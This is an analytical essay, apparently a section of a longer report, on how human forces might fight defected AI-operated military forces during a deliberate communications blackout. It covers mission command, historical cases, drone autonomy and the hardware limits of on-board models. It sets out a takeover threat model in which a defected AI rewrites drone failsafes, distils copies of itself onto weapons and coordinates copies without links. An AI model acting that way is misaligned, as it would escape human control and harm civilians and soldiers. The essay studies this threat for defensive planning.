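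If every link is dead, a unit that works through the card one step at a time could spend almost an hour getting to the third method. The card therefore sends units straight to couriers and paper when satellite contact and the main tactical data link fail together. Lieutenant General Matthew McFarlane, who commands the US Army's I Corps, thinks the step-by-step approach is "dead", because an enemy can jam several bands at once and target anything that transmits. He would replace it with software that splits messages and sends the pieces over many routes at the same time. That may work well against jamming, but it would do little in a deliberate blackout, which closes most of the routes. Commanders who no longer trust their AI also might not want software choosing among the routes that remain.

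Runners and buried telephone wire emit no signal, though an enemy who finds the wire can listen in. An older U.S. Army signal manual recommends laying wire along two separate paths, so that one shell does not cut both, and sending messengers by varied routes so that the enemy can't ambush them. In *Fighting as Intended*, Pence (2021), an Army colonel, argues for bringing back much of this equipment. He notes that wire, fibre-optic cable and field telephones have left American inventories, and suggests rugged vehicles and motorcycles for couriers. Headquarters would need more people to carry messages and mark maps by hand, and fewer to run computer networks. The Army has started to agree about cable. Its October 2026 guidance calls for fibre-optic ground networks because Army communications are "overly reliant on vulnerable space-based links", according to The Vanguard USA's *How the Army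 Fights says homeland is no longer a sanctuary* (2026).

These methods suit some kinds of fighting better than others. Wire works well for a force that stays put, such as a battalion in trenches, but is nearly useless for one that advances 30 kilometres in a day. A courier can carry a lot of information, including a marked map of the whole sector, but the information is out of date when it arrives, and even a courier on a motorcycle is too slow to help correct a gun's aim.

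Units can follow standing instructions without contact because they receive them beforehand. The short story that goes with the sample card, the Modern War Institute's *Prologue*, includes a brief set. A division commander who is losing the network tells units to keep moving, act on the intent, defer to the neighbouring unit if cut off, and carry on with their tasks for the next twelve hours. Large drones must keep to fixed corridors, and air defence crews must fire only at what they can see unless they have a reliable picture of the sky. The story is fiction and its division wins, but it also shows the danger of improvising, when an officer without contact fires on local judgment and the shell lands among friendly cavalry.

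Backup communications plans often fail because nobody has tried them. In early 2024 the US Army's III Armored Corps was commanding a division in an exercise in the Mojave Desert when a network component at the corps failed, without any enemy action. The corps had no voice, data or backup link to the division for four days. Bradley and Almanza, who coordinate artillery and targeting at the corps, describe the episode in *PACE on Paper, Silence on the Gun Line*. They think many backup plans are written only to meet a requirement. Some plans run all four layers of communication over one network, so one fault can disable them all. Others depend on a radio that the subordinate division never received. They recommend that exercises disable the main system on the first day, and that commanders' evaluations cover how well their units switch to backups. A corps that expected a blackout might have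 done better, though it would have needed couriers and equipment that it had practised with.

### Three cases

The best-known American success by scattered soldiers was in Sicily. On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots blew US paratroopers far from their landing zones. About 3,400 men took part, and many became casualties before they reached the ground. Without waiting to regroup, small groups of survivors cut telephone lines, blocked roads and attacked nearby targets that looked German or Italian. One force with a fraction of its planned strength took 16 pillboxes. Defenders assumed that each attack came from a large unit, and the worst German reports overstated the number of paratroopers tenfold.

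The Army includes the episode in its manual to teach initiative, and credits a popular military website for part of the account, so it is not a neutral history. Still, it shows that troops can act on their knowledge of the mission during a blackout. The men knew that they had to form a buffer in front of a landing from the sea, and small attacks anywhere in the area helped. They also benefited from the confusion of their human opponents, whereas an enemy with drones overhead might count them correctly. Paratroopers in Sicily could also usually recognise the enemy by uniform.

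Millennium Challenge 2002 is the most often cited case of low-technology command beating a networked force. The exercise combined live manoeuvres with computer simulation to evaluate a concept for fast, information-rich war, and more than 13,500 American service members took part at 25 sites. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing "Red" force. The U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002) reported that he sent orders by simulated motorcycle messenger to avoid American electronic surveillance. He also launched aircraft with light signals instead of radio. His forces then severely damaged the American "Blue" fleet in the simulation.

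Van Riper set out his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), a report that the government later partly declassified. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience judged that the attack had put many ships out of action, including major warships. Blue needed enough ships to continue, so the controllers ruled that the attack had destroyed only four, none of them major. Staff then found that the simulation had wrongly prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When the naval officer removed every hit by such missiles, his total fell by only one ship. Other rules also favoured Blue, including one that allowed only Blue to start a fight at night. From 29 July the exercise director gave instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper wrote that Blue no longer faced a "thinking and adaptive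 enemy".

The organisers had reasons to intervene, since thousands of troops were waiting to carry out scheduled live landings and a sunken fleet would have ended the experiment early. The setup had also made the ships easy to hit, by placing them close to Red's coast and among neutral traffic that limited their automatic defences. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* calls the event the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date. The constraints Van Riper listed make it hard to accept that the event was realistic, or to interpret his own victory.

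Millennium Challenge supports a fairly narrow conclusion about communications. Red chose to stay off the air rather than being forced off it, and it used its radio-silent methods for an opening attack, when a force can plan most of its moves in advance. Van Riper also kept track of his units through staff briefings with pictures taken from the simulation's screens, and by visiting his subordinate commanders in their rooms. Real motorcycle couriers would have brought him older and less detailed news. Human forces could probably organise a first strike on defected AI-operated forces by courier, but the exercise gives little idea of how they would manage on the third day, after both sides had departed from their plans.

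Iraq's army in 1991 looks like the opposite case, because Saddam Hussein's government kept tight control of its officers, who had good reason to fear the consequences of acting alone. The American-led coalition bombed telephone exchanges, command bunkers and bridges that carried cables, and then overran Iraqi forces in a ground campaign of about 100 hours. The defeat is consistent with the idea that centralised armies suffer more in a blackout, but the war can't show how much of it came from lost communications, because the coalition had also bombed the troops themselves for more than five weeks and had better tanks, sights and training. The links also didn't fail completely, since Baghdad could still order a withdrawal from Kuwait and some Republican Guard units moved to meet the attack.

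### How often armies practise it

Few American officers openly oppose mission command, but War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, quoted General Stephen Townsend and two colleagues in 2019 as saying that bureaucracy at home bases is "often" at odds with it. An officer who needs several signatures to book a training range gets little experience of acting alone. The Army acknowledged in its October 2026 guidance that, after two decades of counterinsurgency, its units had rarely had to hide their electronic signals, according to Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026).

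Good communications links make the problem worse. In the Marine Corps' fictional battle, a battalion commander named Hewson watches his platoons move across a computer screen, pleased with how much control he has. He sees what looks like an excellent route up a small valley and orders a platoon to take it. Lieutenant Connors, who is standing in front of the valley, finds it choked with thorn bushes, and her scouts have found a better way 200 yards ahead. She can expect complaints from headquarters either way, for being slow if she follows the order or for disobeying it if she uses her judgment.

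Connors would have been better off in a blackout. Losing the links also cuts off bad instructions from people who can't see the ground, a small gain for humans compared with everything they lose. It only helps if lieutenants are used to making their own decisions. One who has spent years under a commander like Hewson may wait for orders. The Army writes that subordinates shouldn't wait for communications to break down before learning to act on their commander's intent.

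Some forces rehearse fighting with poor communications. In summer 2025, American commanders practised decentralised decisions in degraded conditions during a simulated exercise run from an air base in New Mexico, according to the 505th Command and Control Wing's *Forging the Fight Together*. In Europe, an Air Force squadron runs a two-week exercise called Heavy Rain, in which units lose networks and radio bands. Colonel Leland Cowie, whose wing includes the squadron, told SIGNAL, a military communications magazine, that this was "the only place I think in the Air Force where this is occurring". He was praising the exercise, but his remark implies that most of the Air Force gets no such practice. Army signal officers told DefenseScoop that units could do far more of this training at their home bases, where soldiers spend most of their time, instead of waiting to visit a large training centre.

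Ukraine may be better evidence than any exercise, since its army has had to change under fire. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Dynamic Support Relationships* reports that Ukrainian command posts have become much smaller and deal less directly with the units below them, to limit their exposure. War can evidently force an army to operate with less direct contact between command posts and units, but the Ukrainians learned to do this over years of fighting, and an army whose machines suddenly defected would not have that long to adapt.

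### What initiative can't supply

Even a perfectly trained battalion sees only its own surroundings. Pence thinks the abilities most at risk in a blackout are collecting information and finding distant targets. American ground headquarters rely mostly on satellites and drones for both. Human scouts could do some of this work, but when Pence wrote in 2021, US corps and divisions had no crewed reconnaissance formations of their own, and their staffs were not used to working from scouts' spoken and written reports. The problem is worse in space operations. The U.S. Space Force acknowledges that its units can rarely act in isolation, because few of them can see the whole situation. They also can't replace the fuel that a satellite burns in a mistaken manoeuvre.

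How well human forces fight without contact also depends on the kind of operation. The U.S. Army expects tighter central control when several units must act at the same moment, as when they breach a minefield, land troops by helicopter or cross a river under fire. A pursuit, or an advance to find the enemy, leaves much more room for initiative. A blackout would therefore hurt human forces less when they are holding ground or ambushing than when they are carrying out complicated assaults. Seizing a defended data centre would be especially difficult, because it would probably need engineers, infantry and artillery to arrive in the right order.

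Commanders also reserve some decisions that subordinates may not make. Few governments would want a captain to decide whether to destroy a power station that supplies hospitals, let alone whether to use a nuclear weapon. Such choices might arise late in a war against an ordinary invader, but they could arise on the first day against defected AI-operated forces, because the enemy's servers, factories and electricity would be in the defenders' own cities.

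One response is to move the missing support closer to the units that need it. Ukraine now places electronic warfare teams in companies and air defence units in battalions, so a platoon attack can have both without calling on a distant headquarters. The drawback is that support spread out this way is harder to concentrate where it is most needed. A division that keeps 12 rocket launchers together can fire all 12 in support of any brigade in range. If it gives three to each of four brigades before a blackout, no brigade can get more than three, even when it is in serious trouble.

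Pence proposes preparing some units to fight without satellites and vulnerable networks from the start. They would have scouts, couriers and plenty of firepower, so a blackout would affect them little. They would go in first and destroy whatever was cutting communications, and better-connected forces would follow. The plan makes sense against a jammer. If the humans had imposed the blackout themselves, the units would have no jammer to destroy and would help only by fighting better than the enemy while the blackout lasted.

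Senior leaders can also grant conditional authority in advance. A general might allow a brigade to destroy a certain bridge if armed machines reach it and nobody has heard from headquarters for six hours. This lets the brigade act without contact, but only if the general foresaw the situation. The condition could also be met by accident, for example if a broken antenna caused the six hours of silence.

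### An enemy that was part of the army

Mission command depends on trust that people build over months of shared training. In each of the cases above, soldiers also knew roughly who was on their side. If an army's own AI turned against it, a unit out of contact might first have to find out what was still on its side.

Machines would be the most obvious difficulty. Suppose a battalion has 20 armed ground robots and its commander guesses that two have defected, without knowing which. With 18 loyal robots and two defected ones, keeping all 20 running makes sense only if one defected robot does less harm than nine loyal robots do good. A cautious commander would switch them all off and accept the loss. In a blackout, every battalion would make its own guess. One might keep its robots running while the next decided to shoot any robot it saw, and the two could meet without knowing what the other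 had decided.

Losing AI hurts a force more when its officers also use it to make decisions. The essay in War on the Rocks describes a hypothetical infantry company in 2028 whose squads include autonomous vehicles with mortars and attack drones. Algorithms suggest where to fight and officers refine the suggestions, making command a "fusion of human and machine judgment". Without AI, that company would lose weapons, scouts and its usual way of thinking through a problem. Its officers may also have less practice making decisions unaided than those of an older army with worse equipment.

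Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, propose using AI to condense reports going up to commanders and guidance going down to the front. This could help in ordinary wars, when commanders have more data than they can read. After a defection, however, a captain might wonder whether the software had changed the general's meaning in last week's guidance. Pence describes a milder version of this worry, in which an enemy corrupts American data so badly that US forces switch off their advanced communications rather than risk killing friendly forces or civilians.

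Soldiers can verify orders and colleagues more easily face to face. In the Marine Corps story, Captain Takashima accepts an almost unbelievable report because he has known the pilot for years, and the two quickly agree on a plan because they once practised a similar one on a map. An AI could imitate the pilot's voice on the radio, but it couldn't meet Takashima in person. Paper orders with a signature and a password offer some of the same protection, provided that no AI system had access to the passwords. Familiarity mainly helps small units whose members know each other, but a reservist from another region who arrives with surprising orders would be harder to trust.

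The AI side would also understand the humans' method. The manuals are public, and AI that helped staff officers draft an order would know the commander's intent as well as any captain does. It could not be sure how a cut-off battalion would act, since the method leaves that open, but it could make a good guess about what the battalion was trying to protect. Commanders could change the intent after a defection, but they would have to send the new version to everyone by courier.

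Units that lose contact with their commanders might have to depart from their last orders. Suppose a battalion was last ordered, during planning for a war against a neighbouring state, to guard a supply depot and keep the road open for automated convoys. If those convoys now carry ammunition to the defected AI forces, obeying the order helps the enemy. The order's purpose, to supply the division, gives the battalion only a hint of what to do instead. Instructions written in advance for losing contact during an AI defection would be more useful. They could tell units which machines to disable, where to meet, whose orders to accept and what to leave intact until a senior officer arrives in person. Soldiers would have to carry the instructions on paper, and planners would have to keep them off the AI systems that might defect.

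## What can AI-operated forces do with only the computers they carry?

Soldiers who lose contact can fall back on written instructions and their own judgment, but a drone follows its failsafe, a program that people approved beforehand. Andreas Hellander runs Scaleout, a Swedish company that makes software for AI on drones and other small computers. He says in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that the failsafe usually has the drone finish a limited task, return, hold its position or land. The drone's cameras and navigation can keep working, but what else it can do depends on which computer was making its decisions.

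### Three places for the computer

The computer that runs a weapon's AI may be inside the weapon, in a vehicle or container a few kilometres away, or in a distant data centre. One system can use computers in more than one of these places. In a test in California, staff of the American start-up Scout AI entered a command, and a model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) planned the mission. It handed parts of the job to models about a tenth of that size on a ground vehicle and its drones, according to Jacobs in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*. Nobody steered the attack as the vehicle drove to its waypoint and released the drones, one of which blew up an unarmed truck.

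Suppose a defected planning model runs in a data centre 500 kilometres away and directs 200 drones, each carrying a small program that recognises vehicles in video. The program can steer a drone into a truck, but it can't plan a campaign. It also couldn't have chosen to defect, because nothing in it represents a war, a commander or an order. Cutting the long-range link would disconnect the drones from the part of the system that defected and leave nothing in charge of them.

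Those machines might still do a lot of damage in the next hour. If their last instruction was to attack any vehicle on a certain road, they would attack ambulances there too. The defected AI could also have rewritten the failsafe so that drones attacked instead of landing when they lost contact. Either way, the danger would shrink as batteries ran down, since nothing on board could set a new objective.

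A computer near the front is harder to isolate. TechRadar reports that Palantir, a US software company, has begun deploying shipping containers of Nvidia hardware that can work at the front line, as an alternative to large data centres that cheap missiles can easily hit. A defected model in one of these containers could reach nearby drones over short-range radio or through fibre-optic cable, which some Russian and Ukrainian drones unreel behind them because radio jamming doesn't affect it. Switching off satellites and the internet would do little to stop this. People would have to jam the local radio links or find and destroy the container.

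If the defected model runs on the weapon, a blackout takes away only information and outside help. A large model in a data centre might prepare for a blackout by training a small model to imitate it (distillation) and installing the copy on its weapons. The copy would be less capable and might not pursue the same aims, but anyone who found one would have to assume that it might.

### What drones can already do alone

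The simplest kind of on-board autonomy is homing on a target that a person has already chosen. Russia's Molniya, a cheap strike drone made of foam and plywood, can do this, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank. The operator marks a target on the video, and the on-board program follows that moving, high-contrast shape without identifying it, correcting the flight path as it goes. The attack continues even if jamming cuts the link. Early Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, and CSIS cites reports of some 2,200 launches of a later version in September 2025 alone.

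Homing sometimes fails. In combat footage published in January 2024, a Lancet-3, a more expensive Russian drone, locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, another US think tank, describes the episode. Even when homing works, it only lets a drone finish an attack that has already begun, so in a blackout something else would have to find the next target.

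A drone that can navigate without satellites or a pilot can also reach the right area after losing its link. It can do this by comparing the ground below with stored maps, as Russian experts say the Tyuvik strike drone does. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an earlier study based on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. An attacker needs an average of about seven drones for one success at a 15 per cent rate, and 1.3 at 75 per cent. This roughly fits the study's estimate that one or two drones can now do a job that used to take eight or nine.

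These figures are probably the best available guide to how much accuracy a drone loses when its link is broken, because jamming is a major reason ordinary drones miss. They are still rough, because unskilled pilots also contributed to the lower figure, some of the people interviewed had products to sell, and a strike could count as accurate if it landed within a "reasonable radius". A person still chose the target, so a blackout that began before launch would prevent many of these attacks. Few drones had the equipment. In 2024 Ukraine started buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year.

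Finding targets matters more to a defected force, because drones that can find their own targets can keep starting new attacks. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a trial at −18 °C in Karlskoga, Sweden. All the computing ran on the drone's Jetson Orin Nano, one of a family of small Nvidia modules that drone makers use widely. The software looked for missile launchers, command vehicles and radar vehicles in images, estimated each one's distance from its apparent size, ranked them with a scoring formula, and sent the drone after the top-ranked one. If that vehicle went out of sight, the drone flew to the vehicle's last known position and looked again.

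The recogniser took about 30 milliseconds per picture, during which a drone flying at 20 metres a second moves 60 centimetres. The software located targets to within one or two metres by averaging several sightings. No operator or outside computer took part in the pursuit. But people had picked the three kinds of vehicle and the scoring rules in advance, and the company doesn't say how many flights or failures there were. It mentions drift in satellite positioning as a source of error, so the trial is better evidence for finding targets than for navigating without satellites.

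Russia removed the communications link from its V2U strike drone during the war. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a version with satellite navigation and a mobile-phone modem that used a Ukrainian SIM card. An operator could fly it manually, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. CSIS writes that the V2Us Ukraine intercepted that October and November had no modem or other external link. This left no control link to jam. The drones used a laser altimeter to fly low over the terrain, and a Jetson Orin computer on board ran YOLOv5, an image recogniser, to look for vehicles, infrastructure and people.

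It is less clear what the V2U decides for itself. In May 2025, seven of them reportedly circled over the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in the marketplace. CSIS believes the drones left their planned route after detecting a crowd. But V2Us still carried modems that summer, so an operator may have picked the market. Calibre Defence also doubted how well the drones could choose targets, since both armies move troops in ordinary civilian vehicles. The later version has no modem, so an operator is less likely to be directing it in flight. It must either select its own targets or fly to a place that somebody chose before launch.

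An earlier Ukrainian case depends on the account of one drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy. He said that in about mid-2024, ten drones near the town of Chasiv Yar cut their own communications, searched for targets with on-board AI and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the strikes. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed the story and probably won't. If the account is true, small groups of drones could find and attack people on their own about two years before the story became public in June 2026. The account doesn't show how often the drones missed, or whether they could have done the same near civilians.

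Wreckage from the city of Zaporizhzhia provides firmer evidence. *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (The Insider, 2026) reports that a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station there on 6 July 2026, killing three people. The drone carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer and had no antennas. Ukrainian officials and specialists concluded that its operators had sent it towards a particular place, and that it had then chosen its own target and missed. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, New York Times) covers the investigation. The Jetson Orin isn't on sale in Russia, but buyers can get it from resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026).

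An army trains its recognisers to find an enemy's vehicles, but a defected force would need them to find that army's own trucks and tanks. The Russians and Ukrainians mostly don't have this problem. The AI would have to retrain the recognisers and install the new versions before the links failed. Even then, if both sides drove the same models of vehicle, a drone without a link might be unable to tell a defected truck from a loyal one unless the defected trucks carried a mark it could see.

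### How much changed between 2025 and 2026

On 2 June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. It quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested drones with machine vision for almost two years and still called the technology "raw". The manufacturer said small piloted drones could not recognise targets 500 metres away and had trouble homing on moving targets. Both armies had put more effort into fibre-optic drones, which were simple and worked. CSIS's study of Ukraine also found that full autonomy was "not yet present" on the battlefield, but it reported much better target recognition, at an average range of one kilometre in combat.

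The institute already knew about the V2U, which Russia was launching 30 to 50 times a day, but treated those flights as tests. That was reasonable in June 2025, but within months homing had become standard on all mass-produced Molniyas and the V2U was flying without a modem. Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (January 2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, described both armies fielding drones that could increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control. The strike in Zaporizhzhia then showed that a version of the cheap Molniya could choose a target, not only follow one.

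Autonomous target selection still looks uncommon. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, from August 2026, concludes that drones are becoming more autonomous but still require a lot of work from pilots. An AI that took over such drones would need the communications links that pilots use to control them.

How much a blackout hurts the AI side would therefore depend heavily on what kinds of drone it has. Suppose it has 1,000 strike drones of equal value, of which 800 need remote control throughout, 150 can home on a target chosen for them, and 50 can find their own targets. After a blackout, only the 50 can start new attacks, so the AI side keeps 5 per cent of its drone power. If 500 could find their own targets, it would keep 50 per cent. If human forces kept 40 per cent of their own power, the blackout would hurt the AI side more in the first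 case and the human side more in the second. These numbers are invented and count only drones, but they show that a software update to 450 machines could change which side a blackout hurts more.

### Changing the plan

A drone that can find targets may still be unable to adapt its mission sensibly when conditions change. UAVBench tests this judgment with multiple-choice questions about drone missions. In one question, a fixed-wing drone is searching for survivors near an airport. It has 30 per cent of its battery in reserve and poor satellite positioning, and the crosswind gets stronger with height. The right answer is to descend to 60 metres and adjust the search pattern. Climbing to 180 metres would break a height limit, and going straight home would be overcautious.

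Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, gave 2,000 of these questions to models small enough that a drone might carry them. The best, H2O Lightning, has 4 billion parameters and got 77.65 per cent right on a desktop Mac. In the benchmark's own results, the best large model, with 235 billion parameters, scored 83.55 per cent. A program that always picked answer C would have scored 25.30 per cent.

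The six-point gap grows over a long mission. If a mission needs ten correct decisions in a row and errors are independent, the small model completes 0.7765¹⁰ ≈ 8 per cent of missions and the large one 0.8355¹⁰ ≈ 17 per cent. Real missions can succeed despite some mistakes, so both models would do better than that. On the other hand, every question came with seven possible answers, one of them right, while a drone alone behind enemy lines would have to think of the options before choosing one.

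The models were harder to run on suitable hardware than on the Mac. Michelson and colleagues tried to move four decision models, including H2O Lightning, to a small Qualcomm board for robots with about 5 GB of usable memory. Only H2O Lightning got as far as answering questions, and its probabilities failed a check against the original's. The board's software didn't support some of the models' operations, conversion altered the numbers, and the board limited how much memory a program could claim in a single block. A capable AI with time and access to the hardware could probably solve these engineering problems before a defection, but it would have much more trouble after the links were cut.

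Two ordinary language models ran properly on the board. At the speeds measured, they took roughly 4 to 17 seconds to answer a question, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres a second covers 80 to 340 metres. That is fast enough to decide whether to return home but too slow to dodge an interceptor. Designers therefore leave steering to faster, simpler programs and use the language model to choose among broad actions.

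Larger models have done better at planning from scratch. *Contextualized Autonomous Drone Navigation using LLMs Deployed in Edge-Cloud Computing* (2025) tested whether models could understand a map with three obstacles, change it correctly, and turn the result into flight instructions and commands. Models with more than 70 billion parameters did best, passing all five tests. Small models have improved since, but a defected force that wanted its drones to plan for themselves would still prefer to give them large ones.

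### Why a large model is hard to carry

Memory is the first obstacle. Engineers can shrink a model by storing each parameter in only 4 bits, or half a byte. A model with 70 billion parameters then needs

70 × 10⁹ × 0.5 bytes = 35 GB

for the parameters alone. Cameras, navigation and the operating system need memory too. Even a model with one billion parameters takes more than 500 MB at this precision, as *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) notes, which is already a strain for some small devices.

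The model's size also limits its speed. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, so the computer has to read the full 35 GB from memory each time. If its memory can deliver 200 GB a second, the model can produce at most 200 / 35 ≈ 5.7 tokens a second. A 60-token instruction would take over ten seconds. If the model first reasoned for 1,000 tokens, the reasoning would take almost three minutes, during which a drone moving at 20 metres a second would fly 3.5 kilometres.

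Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a bigger and heavier module than the one in the Swedish trial, has 64 GB of memory, which it can read at about 205 GB a second. A dense 70-billion-parameter model would therefore fit but run slowly. The table gives the same calculation for other models.

| Type of model | Parameters stored | Parameters used per token | Memory at 4 bits | Most tokens per second at 200 GB/s |
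|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dense | 4 billion | 4 billion | 2 GB | 100 |
| Fairly small, dense | 9 billion | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | 44 |
| Large, dense | 70 billion | 70 billion | 35 GB | 5.7 |
| Very large, partly used | 235 billion | 22 billion | 117.5 GB | 18 |

Actual speeds are lower. NVIDIA's *What Are the Best Platforms for Running Open-Source AI Models on Drones* (2026) gives 9 tokens a second for a 9-billion-parameter model on the Jetson Orin Nano Super, a small module whose memory is slower than the table's figure.

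The last row of the table describes Qwen3-235B-A22B, the large model that did best on UAVBench. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides its parameters into groups and uses only some of them for each token. It could write about three times as fast as the dense model of 70 billion parameters, but it needs more than three times the memory, because all the groups must stay in memory in case the next token needs them. That suits a truck or a container with plenty of memory but doesn't help a small drone much.

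Decision models like H2O Lightning avoid part of the speed problem because they return a probability for each option instead of writing out an answer. The drone takes the most probable option, but something else has to supply the options.

Power is scarce on anything that flies. Suppose a small drone can fly for 30 minutes, using 200 watts to stay in the air and 10 watts for its computer. A 60-watt computer would raise the total from 210 to 260 watts and cut the flight to about 24 minutes, before counting the extra weight. Heat also slows chips. In their timing tests, Michelson and colleagues let the Qualcomm board's graphics processor cool to 50 °C before each round, which a drone in the middle of an attack could not do.

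A communications link can save much of this energy. *AVERY* (2025) split a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model between a drone and a remote computer, which used about 94 per cent less energy than running the whole model on the drone. In a blackout, a drone designed for this arrangement would need about 17 times as much energy to do the same work, and it might not have room for the whole model.

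Old hardware also limits what a defected AI could do. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted in 2022 that chips in equipment with a long service life may be too old to run current AI models. An AI could rewrite the software on a ten-year-old vehicle in minutes, but a person or machine would have to open the vehicle to replace its computer.

On-board models also don't usually learn in flight. Hellander says controlled retraining normally happens on a ground computer, and Scaleout warns that camouflage and unfamiliar targets make a recogniser less accurate over time. In a blackout, people could paint their trucks, hang nets over them or build decoys, and cut-off drones would keep using the recogniser they left with. A container near the front could retrain the drones that returned to it.

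### When the best models might fit on a drone

*General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a 2026 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines how soon general-purpose models could fly drones without help. It finds that they can't yet match human pilots. Small models react quickly but can't handle many of the complicated decisions in battle. Large models can make such decisions, but they haven't been shown to do so reliably in changing conditions, and they are too slow for many drone tasks.

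The most capable models will probably need computers outside the drone, reached over links that an enemy can jam or exploit. Models on the drone avoid that weakness but can do less. GovAI expects armed forces to use both, with sophisticated autonomy coming first from outside computers and small numbers of large, expensive drones, while cheap mass-produced drones remain more limited. If such a force defected, a blackout would separate its best models from most of its weapons. The few large drones carrying such models would be exceptions, but people could look for them and attack them one by one.

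GovAI also expects armed forces to accept less reliable autonomy first where mistakes matter less, such as where no civilians or friendly troops are nearby. A defected AI might not be as cautious. Most armies would reject recognition software that mistakes one bus in ten for a troop carrier, but it could be good enough for an enemy that didn't care about killing civilians. The AI side might therefore get more use out of today's on-board software than its makers intended.

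GovAI forecasts that most drones will be unable to carry a model as capable as the best of 2026 for at least one to three years, if hardware limits and the current trend in model efficiency hold. The forecast covers only whether the model fits, and making it fast and reliable enough to fight could take longer. The best models in data centres will also have improved by then, so a blackout would still cut the AI side off from its most capable planners. But a drone carrying a model as good as today's best might be able to plan, and perhaps defect, on its own, in which case cutting its link would no longer separate it from the model that had defected.

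The timing depends partly on policy. GovAI notes that the leading American AI companies keep their models' parameters private, don't prioritise running them outside data centres, and may refuse to allow copies in combat zones for fear of theft. As a side effect, this caution keeps the most capable models away from weapons. But military planners have good reasons to want models that work without a connection. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that connections will be poor or absent in most future operations, and GovAI suggests that AI companies consider building models for small computers that the military could buy. Drones that can keep fighting through Russian or Chinese jamming would also keep fighting if their own side had to cut their communications.

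Hellander thinks armed forces should be able to establish which model ran on each machine, what its limits were and who approved it. A commander considering a blackout would need that record to judge how many of the defected machines could keep choosing targets without their communications links. The record would have to predate the defection, and it would be safer kept on paper.

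## Can separated AI units still act together?

Paul Scharre, the defence analyst quoted earlier, thinks that 10,000 drones hunting for their own targets are a very different weapon from 10,000 drones that cooperate. In the interview with Rodriguez, he describes swarms that attack from several directions at once, repair their own communications networks and react to an enemy's moves as they happen. He expects the biggest change in command and control. Armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions mainly because no human could give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. Team sports have a similar limit, usually five to a dozen players a side. Scharre suggests that machines could manage something more like a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls. He thinks such warfare will probably arrive over the next several decades.

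Most of that advantage depends on working links. Scharre calls the drones in his swarms "networked", and drones can't divide up targets during an attack unless each learns what the others have seen and done. Under the relative-loss test, a side that gains more from its links also loses more without them. Suppose links triple the AI side's fighting power but raise the humans' by only half. If a blackout removed those gains, the AI side would keep a third of its power and the humans two-thirds. Superhuman coordination would then make the AI side more vulnerable to a blackout, unless its machines could coordinate without links.

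Separated units can carry out some joint actions without communicating. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, the drones used in several so-called swarm attacks, on a Russian airbase, a Syrian military convoy and Saudi oil fields, did not communicate with each other. Drone light shows also follow a preprogrammed routine. A defected AI could prepare attacks in the same way, and its machines would need little more than a target list and a clock. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts per million is off by less than two seconds after a day. Separated machines would find it harder to act together when something happens that the plan didn't cover.

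### What copies know about each other

The best argument that AI units need communication links less than people do is that many of them may be copies, which can predict each other more easily than soldiers can. A machine can predict what a copy will do by working out what it would do itself in the copy's place. Copies that defected for the same reason probably have the same goal, so they would have little to negotiate.

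Theory gives this argument some support. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a program called CliqueBot that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. CliqueBot cooperates only if its opponent's source code is identical to its own, byte for byte. Two copies therefore cooperate even if they play only once, and no opponent can exploit them. Another program, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it can also cooperate with programs that aren't copies.

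Both programs have to read the opponent's code, though. In a blackout, a drone can't inspect another drone 50 kilometres away, so it has to assume that the other still runs the software they started with and that nobody has captured and altered it. Even if that assumption were certain, two drones trying to cooperate could still fly to different bridges.

If AI units can predict each other, human engineers with a copy of the defected model can use the same method to predict them. The engineers could run the copy on an isolated computer, describe a cut-off unit's situation and see what the copy chooses. They would need to know roughly what the unit had seen and be confident that the copy wasn't misleading them.

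### How often would ten units agree?

Copies are most likely to agree when they start from the same information. In a blackout each one sees mainly its own surroundings. Suppose ten AI units want to attack whichever of two bridges the humans have left undefended. They can't confer, and each reads the situation correctly with probability 0.9. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten go to the right bridge is

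0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

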